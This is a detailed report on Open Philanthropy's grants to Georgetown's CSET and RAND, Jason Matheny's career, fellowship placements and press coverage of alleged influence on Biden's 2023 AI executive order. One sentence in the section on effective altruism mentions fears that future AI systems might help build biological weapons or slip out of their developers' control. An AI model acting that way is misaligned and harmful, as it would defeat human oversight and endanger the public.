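# Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND and Georgetown's CSET, and the dispute over its influence on Biden's AI policy

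## Who are Open Philanthropy, RAND and CSET, and why did their ties matter in 2023?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. In 2019 it paid to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and in 2023 it made large gifts to RAND, a research organisation that works mainly for the US government. Jason Matheny was CSET's first director, then held senior technology posts in President Biden's White House, and was running RAND when it received the gifts. In 2023 the administration was writing its main executive order on AI, and journalists, followed by members of Congress, began to ask whether the couple's money had shaped it.

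### The funder and the two research organisations

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff study causes, choose grantees and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Tuna chairs Good Ventures, and Alexander Berger is Open Philanthropy's chief executive. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving because it wanted to serve many donors, and said it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024, so for the years in dispute it seems fair to treat Open Philanthropy's money as essentially Moskovitz and Tuna's.

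Only part of that money goes to AI. The organisation has also paid for malaria vaccine trials, campaigns against factory farming and advocacy for more housing. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public note on the 2019 grant, that its AI giving was still smaller than its giving to global health or scientific research.

CSET opened in early 2019 inside Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology for national security policymakers. Its staff brief officials, testify to Congress, translate Chinese policy documents and publish data on chip supply chains, technical talent and military procurement. By its own count, CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023, produced more than 50 reports and gave over 300 briefings (CSET, 2023). Matheny was its first director, and Dewey Murdick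 led it during the controversy. Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy who had been at CSET since its founding, took over in September 2025.

Nearly all of CSET's early money came from Open Philanthropy. CSET's 2023 donor list had Open Philanthropy alone in the band of $100 million and above, while the next band, $1 million to $6 million, held the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. CSET's funding may be changing. Google.org and an individual donor, Craig Falls, head its list of 2025 gifts (CSET, 2026), and Open Philanthropy is not on it. But that list covers only gifts made that year, and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants were meant to last until 2025.

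RAND is much older and larger. It started in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces, became an independent nonprofit in 1948, and became known for its work on nuclear deterrence, early computing and health insurance. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but the federal government is the dominant funder. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2023 show $396.3 million from contracts and grants, with federal agencies supplying 88 per cent of the American part. RAND also operates four federally funded research and development centres, independent bodies that carry out studies for the government and advise its leaders.

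A private gift of a few million dollars can matter more to RAND than its size beside such sums suggests, because most of RAND's income is for work on specific questions. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics, and that it uses philanthropic money for projects too new or too urgent to attract an ordinary client. Such money gives RAND's leadership more room to choose. Contributions rose from $14.8 million in the year to September 2022 to $74.6 million in the year after, Matheny's first full year in charge. Later in 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million for Matheny to allocate, a modest sum beside that rise. Its importance would depend on how much other uncommitted money RAND had for AI. RAND now does much of this work at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, where it says a large part of the research is independently initiated and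 supported by donors.

### Effective altruism and the quarrel over AI risk

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of time and money do the most good, and then act on the answer. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and charity evaluators such as GiveWell. Its early recommendations were mostly cheap health measures, such as bed nets against malaria. Part of the movement then turned to preventing catastrophes.

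Coefficient Giving compares causes on their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money already goes to them) and tractability (how much further money can achieve). A disaster that could kill everyone scores very high on importance, and when Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety in 2015, hardly any other foundation was doing so. If a programme lowers by one in a million the chance of an event that would kill eight billion people, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure that reduction in risk. Coefficient Giving acknowledges something similar about bioterrorism, where it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates less illuminating and relies more on qualitative comparison.

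Open Philanthropy has long been the effective altruism movement's largest funder, though many of the people it pays have no connection with the movement. In its note on the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, and pointed to his years in global health and to New Harvest, a nonprofit he co-founded. The note is evidence that they shared an outlook before Open Philanthropy gave any money. Both sides of the dispute can use this evidence, because a donor who picks people who already agree with it doesn't need to instruct them.

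By 2023, ties to effective altruism had become a liability in Washington. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, had lost his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud three days after Biden signed the AI order.

In 2023, people who wanted government to act on AI disagreed most sharply over which harms should come first. One camp, which included many effective altruists, worried most about what future systems might do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or slip out of their developers' control. Its members tended to ask for safety tests on the largest models, reports to the government, and tight security around the model files. The other camp, strongest among civil rights groups and researchers on the social effects of algorithms, focused on documented harms, such as face recognition that had led police to arrest the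 wrong people, hiring software that repeated past discrimination, and the mass collection of personal data. It wanted privacy and civil rights law enforced against systems already in use.

The two camps argued publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had described the biases and costs of large language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the people existing systems were harming.

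Much of this disagreement is about evidence. Present harms have identifiable victims, while the case for catastrophic harms rests on forecasts and laboratory tests, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why officials should act on forecasts first. People worried about catastrophic risks reply that a rule written after an engineered pandemic comes too late, and that AI capabilities were improving fast enough to make waiting dangerous. The two sides also disagree about whether these risks compete for officials' attention. If officials have time for only a few AI measures, a donor who pays for experts on one kind of risk pushes the other kind down the list. If the same audits and reporting duties address both kinds, funding experts on one takes little away from the other.

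Critics of regulation instead questioned the motive for safety rules, suspecting that costly ones may protect the large companies that can afford to follow them. In 2024 letters quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Republican senator Ted Cruz accused large AI companies of advancing an anti-competitive agenda from inside the administration. So both people who wanted different AI rules and people who wanted fewer complained about Open Philanthropy.

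In 2019, Open Philanthropy's position was recognisably that of the catastrophic-risk camp. In its note on CSET, it wrote that some of the most important dangers of advanced AI were accidents and "emergent effects", meaning outcomes such as arms races that can't be seen by examining any single part of a system. It argued that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make these dangers much worse. It also listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might bring about premature regulation of AI. This is some evidence against the view that the donor was set on regulation from the start, but weak evidence about what it wanted four years later.

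The grantees do not fit neatly on one side either. In 2023 CSET published a framework for classifying real-world AI harms, and much of its work concerns China, chips and the workforce. The research areas of RAND's AI centre, which include engineered pathogens, the security of frontier models and the computing power AI needs, are closer to Open Philanthropy's stated priorities.

### Jason Matheny's career

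Matheny has a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health. Before he joined the intelligence agencies, he worked at Oxford University, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity, among other places, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. His later posts are listed below.

- **2015 to 2018:** director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops advanced technology for the US intelligence agencies. In 2018 he also became a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had created.
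- **From January 2019:** founding director of CSET.
- **March 2021 to June 2022:** senior official in the Biden White House. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists three posts: he coordinated technology and national security at the National Security Council, was deputy director for national security in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and held the rank of deputy assistant to the president.
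- **From 5 July 2022:** president and chief executive of RAND, where he succeeded Michael Rich, as reported in GovConWire's *Jason Matheny to Become RAND Corp President, CEO* (2022).

Matheny left the White House about sixteen months before Biden signed the AI order, and several months before the release of ChatGPT made AI a higher political priority. If he influenced the order's text in 2023, he did so from outside the White House, as head of RAND. His time in the White House is relevant to earlier decisions and to whom he recruited.

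Matheny remained a prominent adviser. On 22 June 2023, he and Murdick, who both led institutions funded by Open Philanthropy, testified at a House Science Committee hearing on AI and the national interest. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), filed with the committee, summarizes his career.

### The executive order and the routes into government

Biden signed the AI executive order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It directed federal agencies to work on subjects from civil rights to immigration. It also set reporting requirements for developers of the largest AI models, the part of the order that comes up most in the dispute. Because it was a presidential order and not a law passed by Congress, the next president could cancel it alone, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

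Critics also looked at how specialists came to work in the agencies and in Congress. The federal government hires slowly and pays far less than technology companies, so agencies often borrow experts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets them borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits for up to two years, extendable to four. Borrowed staff must follow federal ethics rules but often stay on their home institution's payroll, and the two employers agree on who pays.

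The Washington Examiner obtained documents on one such arrangement, for Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought to the White House from CSET. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Under those terms the government, rather than the donor, ends up paying for the official's time, but the official keeps a tie to an employer he may return to and, through it, to that employer's funder. Cruz pressed this point in his letters, writing that there was a reasonable concern that "AI fellows" in the agencies were serving the people who funded their home organisations.

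CSET openly aimed to send people into government. Open Philanthropy's 2019 note listed preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community" among the centre's goals. Two years later, CSET reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder, exists to make such placements. It recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, trains them in how Washington works, and places them as fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its first executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had been a researcher at CSET. A congressional office that takes a fellow gains a specialist it could seldom afford to hire. The office still chooses whom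 to accept, but Horizon and, indirectly, its funders influence which kinds of specialist are available.

In 2023 and 2024, critics cited these connections to accuse Open Philanthropy of giving one donor's views strong influence over the Biden administration's AI policy by funding the institutions and people who advised the administration.

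## How much did Open Philanthropy give, and on what terms?

Between January 2019 and September 2025, Open Philanthropy committed about $102 million to CSET and about $56 million to RAND. The money mattered far more to CSET, which got most of its income from Open Philanthropy for years. At RAND, the gifts made up about 4 per cent of the money received from clients and donors over three years. But RAND's president could decide how to spend most of Open Philanthropy's money, and RAND has little other discretionary funding.

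### The founding grant to CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET. It said the grant was large compared with its earlier individual grants, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended several of the gifts to RAND, so he was involved in much of its funding for both institutions.

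Open Philanthropy justified the grant by predicting that calls for government action would become more frequent if AI research kept advancing quickly. It thought large funding decisions and regulation could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details nobody could foresee in 2019. If so, paying for good advisers made more sense than backing a particular policy.

Open Philanthropy worried about the pursuit of technological superiority, as did Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, whose report *Technology Roulette* set out the argument. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report. It praised CSET's founders as well qualified to give "safety-conscious advice", and it described the centre's planned work as nonpartisan technical analysis. Those descriptions are compatible if a careful analyst would end up worried about safety anyway, but critics who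 thought the catastrophic risks exaggerated would not accept that premise.

Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy spoke on background to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected Matheny and considered him well informed. Most of the founding team had worked in government. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning in the office of the defence secretary, and James Baker had been a federal appeals judge. Murdick had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA. Ben Buchanan was a faculty fellow. Toner was the only member Open Philanthropy listed as its own former employee.

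Open Philanthropy published its doubts about the grant along with its reasons for making it. It thought the grant might be too early, because so little was known about advanced AI that CSET might have no useful advice to give. It was also concerned about premature regulation, but believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. And it expected any new organisation to run into unforeseen problems. It still called the grant an excellent bet under its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

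The remaining risk was that Matheny might leave. Open Philanthropy wrote that his leadership contributed substantially to its case for the grant, and that without him it would have to reconsider its support for CSET's future plans. This is the closest the published terms come to a condition. It gave Georgetown a financial reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought of the centre's director, but it did not limit what CSET's researchers could conclude.

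### What Open Philanthropy did when Matheny left

In January 2021, two months before Matheny left CSET for the White House, Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for the center. In August, after he had left, it recommended $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

CSET received more money after its first director left. The August grant averaged about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million for the founding grant. Open Philanthropy described it as an addition to the original support, particularly for CSET's work on security and AI. Its note on the grant is a few sentences long and does not mention Matheny. Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider its support. If it did, it did not publish its reasoning.

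Murdick, who had taken over as director, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk." He called the new one "validation funding" for a model that was starting to have good policy outcomes. CSET announced the new grant as a vote of confidence from its main funder in its work and policy outcomes. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports.

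This can support either side of the later dispute. Funders should renew grants for good work, and CSET had good evidence of demand for its work, including citations by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the conservative American Enterprise Institute. But a centre that knows its funder considers policy outcomes when deciding on renewal has some reason to prefer outcomes the funder will like. Neither Murdick nor CSET said which outcomes had counted.

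Both later grants were for general support, so CSET could spend them on salaries, data and running costs without promising particular studies. Murdick said this let researchers work on the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. The grants still had broad terms. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement, and that this trust was fundamental to expanding the grant.

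Reported totals for CSET differ because they count different things. The three grants that Open Philanthropy published add up to $101.92 million. CSET announced the 2021 agreement as a $42 million increase that brought its total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy listed that grant as $38.92 million, and neither organization explained the difference of about $3 million. Another reported total, $97 million, equals the founding $55 million plus the $42 million, so it appears to leave out the $8 million from January 2021. With the January grant included, the total is $102 million on Open Philanthropy's figures and $105 million on CSET's, so "over $100 million" is right and $97 million is slightly too low.

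The August 2021 grant seems to be the last that Open Philanthropy published for CSET, though payments continued. Grantable, a database built from American tax filings, lists a payment of $17.89 million from Good Ventures to Georgetown for CSET in 2023. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists the same payment as the foundation's largest grant of 2024, which is probably the year of the filing. The payment was most likely an instalment of the earlier grants, so adding it to the $102 million would probably count the same money twice.

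### The gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy funded a small RAND study in 2014. After Matheny became RAND's president, Open Philanthropy began giving much larger sums, mostly for him to allocate.

| Date of award | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme, and a research fund for emerging technology and security |
| Undated, probably 2023 | $14 million | Research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training of specialists |
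| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme and research fund, the Pardee RAND Graduate School, and a new centre for China studies |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and research fund |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
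| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | AI evaluation |

The eight awards add up to $56 million, or $42 million without the biosecurity gift. Open Philanthropy classed nearly all of the $42 million under its programme on risks from advanced AI, but some of it paid for other things. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, the note on the October 2023 gift, lists China studies and RAND's graduate school alongside the training programme and the research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* gives the same list for the May 2025 gift. Neither note shows how Matheny divided the money, so readers cannot tell from them how much went to AI.

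Open Philanthropy published much less about its reasons than it had in 2019. For the first gift (the date is from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*), it wrote that it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and that RAND was well placed to use the money. It gave the same two reasons for the $2.5 million gift of 2024. It did not list any risks for either gift, return to its earlier worry about premature regulation, or say what it hoped RAND would find or change.

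Other staff recommended some of the money. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, recommended the $14 million gift. Open Philanthropy named Trevor Levin, of its AI governance team, as the person responsible for the $6 million.

Open Philanthropy's note on the biosecurity gift is undated, but it names Matheny as RAND's president, so the gift can't be earlier than July 2022. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, worth $39.3 million in total. Two of the 2023 payments, $5.5 million and $10.5 million, are clearly the April and October gifts. Four others match none of the AI gifts: $10 million in 2023, $2 million in 2024, and $666,667 in each year. These four add up to $13.3 million, and a third payment of $666,667 would bring them to exactly $14 million. They are probably instalments of the biosecurity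 gift, which would mean that Good Ventures began paying it in 2023.

The published gifts and the payments do not match exactly. Good Ventures made two payments of $2.5 million in 2024, but only one has an obvious counterpart among the published gifts. The $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center does not appear among the payments. Good Ventures may have paid it after 2024, or the money may have reached RAND another way. For its 2025 financial year, RAND lists a gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages giving accounts for donors, "as recommended by Coefficient Giving". Such a gift would not appear as a payment from Good Ventures to RAND.

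Accounts of the controversy put Open Philanthropy's 2023 giving to RAND at either $16 million or more than $15 million. The April and October gifts total $16 million, and "more than $15 million" is probably a looser description of the same sum. Both figures leave out biosecurity funding. Tax filings show that Good Ventures paid RAND $26.7 million in 2023, so the critics' figures, if anything, understated the foundation's total giving.

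$16 million is too high an estimate of the money that could have affected the AI executive order. Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million of it in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. RAND can hardly have spent much of that on work that reached the drafters, although Matheny may have known the gift was coming. The only AI money that arrived early enough to matter was the $5.5 million from April, and part of that was for training.

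### How a discretionary gift differs from a grant or a contract

Open Philanthropy's 2014 grant to RAND is an example of an ordinary project grant. Vermont was considering whether to legalise marijuana, and a new law required state officials to report on the likely consequences. RAND asked for money to do the study. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, the RAND researcher Beau Kilmer thought a useful report would cost at least $123,000. The state had found $20,000, and Good Ventures paid the other $103,000. The law fixed some of the topics and set a deadline of 15 January 2015. The funder knew what it was paying for and could judge from the finished report whether the money had been well spent.

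Government contracts specify even more. According to the notes to RAND's accounts, each research contract states the work RAND will do, the stages or timetable, and when the client will receive the final report. RAND earns the money as it does the work, and its invoices are normally due in 30 days. On US government contracts, it also recovers overheads at rates it negotiates with the Defense Contract Management Agency, which can audit the spending. Research contracts with government and other clients brought in $335 million in the year to September 2025, nearly four fifths of RAND's income from contracts and grants.

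When Open Philanthropy makes a discretionary gift to RAND, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decides how to spend the money. RAND does not have to produce a particular report in return, and Matheny can fund work that research contracts seldom cover, such as training people for policy jobs.

A gift on these terms gives the funder less control over any single study than a project grant would. Open Philanthropy chose the subject of the Vermont report when it agreed to pay for it, but it let Matheny choose the AI studies. This is the best argument that the RAND gifts did not pay for particular conclusions. However, Open Philanthropy gave the money because of Matheny's record and already shared much of his outlook, so it had little need to instruct him. Such gifts are also harder for outsiders to check, because the published notes don't link any RAND report to the money that funded it.

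The timing of the gifts gave Open Philanthropy some further leverage. It had promised CSET five years of funding at the outset, so CSET could have displeased it in the second year without an immediate crisis. RAND received a new gift every few months, and Open Philanthropy could have withheld any of them. The strength of this leverage depends on how badly RAND's AI programmes needed the next gift.

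It is also not quite clear how much legal freedom RAND had in spending the gifts. RAND divides its income into money with and without donor restrictions. Money that RAND's own managers earmark still counts as unrestricted, so a gift that Matheny could spend on anything should too. RAND recorded only $3.8 million of unrestricted contributions in the year to September 2024, which covers the $10.5 million gift and probably the $5 million one.

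RAND may have recorded the gifts as foundation grants, which go on a different line, or counted the October gift in the previous year because Open Philanthropy had already promised it. The gift letters may also have limited the money to a broad field or a period of time, which would make it restricted in RAND's accounts but still let Matheny pick the projects. RAND's funding page lists Coefficient Giving's 2025 money under unrestricted gifts, and RAND's unrestricted contributions rose to $24.7 million that year. It seems most likely that Matheny did have discretion, but that some of the gifts had to be used for a broad purpose.

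### Who else paid

CSET had other donors from its first year, but they gave much less and usually for something specific. In November 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million over two years for a programme on AI and cybersecurity. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists the programme's first questions: what AI can do for attackers and for defenders, and how accidents might happen in cyber operations. The foundation gave another $275,000 in October 2024, this time for the centre as a whole.

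The Rockefeller Foundation gave $250,000, about a quarter of 1 per cent of what Open Philanthropy had given, for work between November 2023 and February 2025. According to Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University*, the money was for meetings and research on how the federal government might use generative AI to improve citizens' wellbeing and deal with social and environmental problems. This purpose was closer to the interests of people who wanted more attention to AI already in use. When CSET announced its 2021 grant, it also thanked the Public Interest Technology University Network.

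Canary is a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It received the largest outside commitment to AI safety work at RAND that both partners have described publicly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the total at about $38 million, of which about $17 million was for METR, leaving roughly $21 million, presumably for RAND. The Audacious Project, housed at the conference organisation TED, brings donors together to pay for large projects. One Canary donor was the High Tide Foundation, whose filing records $333,334 for the project in 2024.

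Open Philanthropy's money may have contributed even here. RAND's *Canary* names the Audacious Project as the main funder and says that RAND's discretionary research funds also support related work. Open Philanthropy had been paying into funds of that sort since April 2023, but RAND does not say whose money it used.

Several of RAND's other donors belong to the same philanthropic community as Open Philanthropy. For the 2025 financial year, RAND lists Longview, which advises wealthy donors on reducing catastrophic risks, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. It also lists Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs donations to charities it judges to be effective. Founders Pledge, a similar organisation for entrepreneurs, gave $1 million in 2024. Neither RAND's list nor the Founders Pledge filing specifies whether the money was for AI work, so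 some of it may have gone elsewhere. RAND's AI work had more than one backer, but that alone doesn't show that its backers were varied.

RAND's government clients, including the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, also pay for AI research. RAND reports its research spending as a single category, so its accounts don't show how much the government and donors each spend on AI there.

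### How far each institution depended on the money

Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 85 to 97 per cent of donations to CSET, judging by the ranges in CSET's donor disclosures. The 2023 list evidently covers all gifts since 2019, and the next three largest donors gave between $1 million and $6 million each. Open Philanthropy's $102 million would be 85 per cent of the four donors' total if the other three each gave $6 million, and 97 per cent if they each gave $1 million. Donors below $1 million would lower both figures slightly.

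An estimate for 2023 alone is similar. Good Ventures paid CSET $17.89 million that year, or about $284,000 for each of its 63 full-time staff, which is plausible as the full cost of running a research centre in Washington. If the three next-largest donors together gave the maximum of $18 million, spread evenly over CSET's first five years, they gave $3.6 million a year, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 83 per cent of the total in 2023. Its real share was probably higher, unless the payment covered more than one year's costs.

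For RAND, the calculation can use audited income. The table below includes income from contracts, grants and contributions but excludes investment gains because they swing from year to year. It puts the whole biosecurity gift in the first year, both 2024 gifts in the second, and the $6 million gift in the third. It counts the three-year, $10 million award in full in the year Open Philanthropy made it.

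| RAND's year to September | Open Philanthropy's awards | RAND's income from clients and donors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $19.5 million | $470.9 million | 4.1% |
| 2024 | $18.0 million | $459.2 million | 3.9% |
| 2025 | $18.5 million | $522.9 million | 3.5% |

Open Philanthropy's gifts made up 3.9 per cent of RAND's income over the three years, or 2.9 per cent without biosecurity funding. Moving a gift from one year to another changes the yearly shares but not the three-year total. In the first year, which ended a month before Biden signed the AI order, the AI gift alone was 1.2 per cent of income. RAND also publishes a lower income figure for 2025, $469.7 million, which excludes subcontracts and research that RAND started itself. Using that figure raises the 2025 share from 3.5 to 3.9 per cent.

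Grantable's data overstate Good Ventures' share of RAND's funding. Grantable attributes to Good Ventures $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants it lists for RAND between 2020 and 2024, or 79 per cent. But it counts only grants that other American nonprofits reported in their tax filings, which leaves out government contracts and gifts from individuals. RAND's own accounts show $74.6 million in contributions for the 2023 financial year alone, more than Grantable found in five years, so the database clearly misses most of what donors gave.

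Still, most of RAND's income pays for specific studies, so it is fairer to compare Open Philanthropy's awards with the money that RAND's leaders can direct themselves. If RAND recorded all the awards as contributions, they made up about 27 per cent of its contributions over the three years. In the year to September 2024, the awards were worth about twice the $8.4 million that RAND drew from investments its board has set aside.

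By the same test, the gifts were large for RAND's AI work. Open Philanthropy gave $42 million outside biosecurity, about double RAND's apparent share of the Canary money, though some of the $42 million went to China studies and the graduate school. RAND as a whole could easily have done without the gifts, but the training programme and research fund for emerging technology that Matheny set up with the first one would have needed another funder or had to shrink.

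Open Philanthropy was only one reason that donations to RAND rose in these years. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, written when contributions stood at $9.9 million, describes a fundraising campaign with a target of $400 million. By September 2025, a single donor accounted for about 68 per cent of the contributions pledged to RAND but not yet paid, or roughly $35 million. RAND does not name the donor. Open Philanthropy's published awards are too small to account for the sum, so either the money comes from a different donor or Open Philanthropy has made a pledge it has not announced.

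RAND depends most on the federal government, which supplied 92 per cent of its American contract and grant income in 2025. If a research institute tends to please its funders, RAND has far more reason to please federal agencies than to please Moskovitz and Tuna. CSET depended on Open Philanthropy in a similar way in 2023.

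## What did the press report in 2023 and 2024?

Most of the controversy goes back to a series of articles by Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for the Washington news outlet Politico. He wrote them between October 2023 and February 2024, about Open Philanthropy, the people it funds and effective altruism. This account of the articles draws on other outlets and on a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), not on Politico itself. Most of those outlets repeated Bordelon's findings without adding their own, so they provide little further evidence.

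### October 2023: fellows and think tanks

Bordelon's first article on the subject appeared on 13 October 2023, seventeen days before Biden signed the AI order. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised it in Fortune. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI under majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that handle AI.

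The fellows came through the Horizon Institute, which Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Bordelon took much of this from public sources. He found the OpenAI detail in the fellow's biography on Horizon's website, as The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* noted. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes his reporting on an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks, and on photographs that showed at least two fellows in a closed Senate meeting on AI that September. This is good evidence of where the fellows worked and what their backers expected them to do, but it doesn't show that any of them changed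 a bill.

On 19 April 2023, the same month as Open Philanthropy's first large gift to RAND, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott privately emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Naked Capitalism doubted that a busy RAND employee could have done so much work as a private sideline. The doubt is reasonable, but the email doesn't show whether Alstott wrote the plan as part of his job.

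The October article also reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. These total $15.5 million, which is almost certainly the source of the "more than $15 million" in later coverage. The $16 million in Cruz's letter instead includes the October gift and excludes the biosecurity money.

### December 2023: the executive order and a federal grant

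In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write the AI executive order. Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, a machine-written summary, lists his sources as an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter also cites Bordelon's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting requirements.

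The most damaging phrase, "influence operation", came from the unnamed researcher. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative site, the researcher said RAND had become one, and was no longer a "technical assistance operation", because it had proposed key provisions itself instead of only helping the administration carry out its own priorities. The distinction is useful because it depends on who had the idea first. But the recording is much stronger evidence of RAND's involvement, because the speaker was RAND's own president. The researcher was giving a judgement, and Liberty Nation's readers could not tell how much that person had seen.

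On 26 December Bordelon wrote about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Members of the House Science Committee had written to NIST about how the new institute would choose the outside organisations it funded. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) described the letter as a bipartisan request about grant procedure, led by the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren. Bordelon focused on a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND. According to the version that Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* reposted from another outlet, the lawmakers were particularly worried about that partnership.

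DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) pointed out that the letter never names RAND. The committee complained that organisations were making speculative claims about AI's risks and benefits without evidence or proper peer review, and linked to a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example. The letter shows that the committee doubted RAND's research, but the claim that it objected to this particular partnership depends on Bordelon's reporting. DailyAI used "if" when it discussed whether RAND was one of two groups that NIST had reportedly engaged.

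A longer article on 30 December described a culture clash between effective altruists and established Washington. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes that article's best-known line, in which an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the funders' presence in policy circles "an epic infiltration". This anonymous opinion shows that some specialists resented the newcomers, but it's very weak evidence about what the newcomers achieved.

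### February 2024: lobbying

The last article in the series, on 23 February 2024, was about lobbying. *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Are Ramping Up Their Efforts* (Schonauer, 2024) summarised it as saying that two nonprofits with billionaire backing, one of them the Center for AI Policy, had begun to lobby Washington directly about the danger of human extinction, and that many critics saw this as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. Organisations that lobby Congress above a modest threshold have to register and report their spending, so anyone can check the claim about lobbying, but those reports don't establish the motive that critics alleged.

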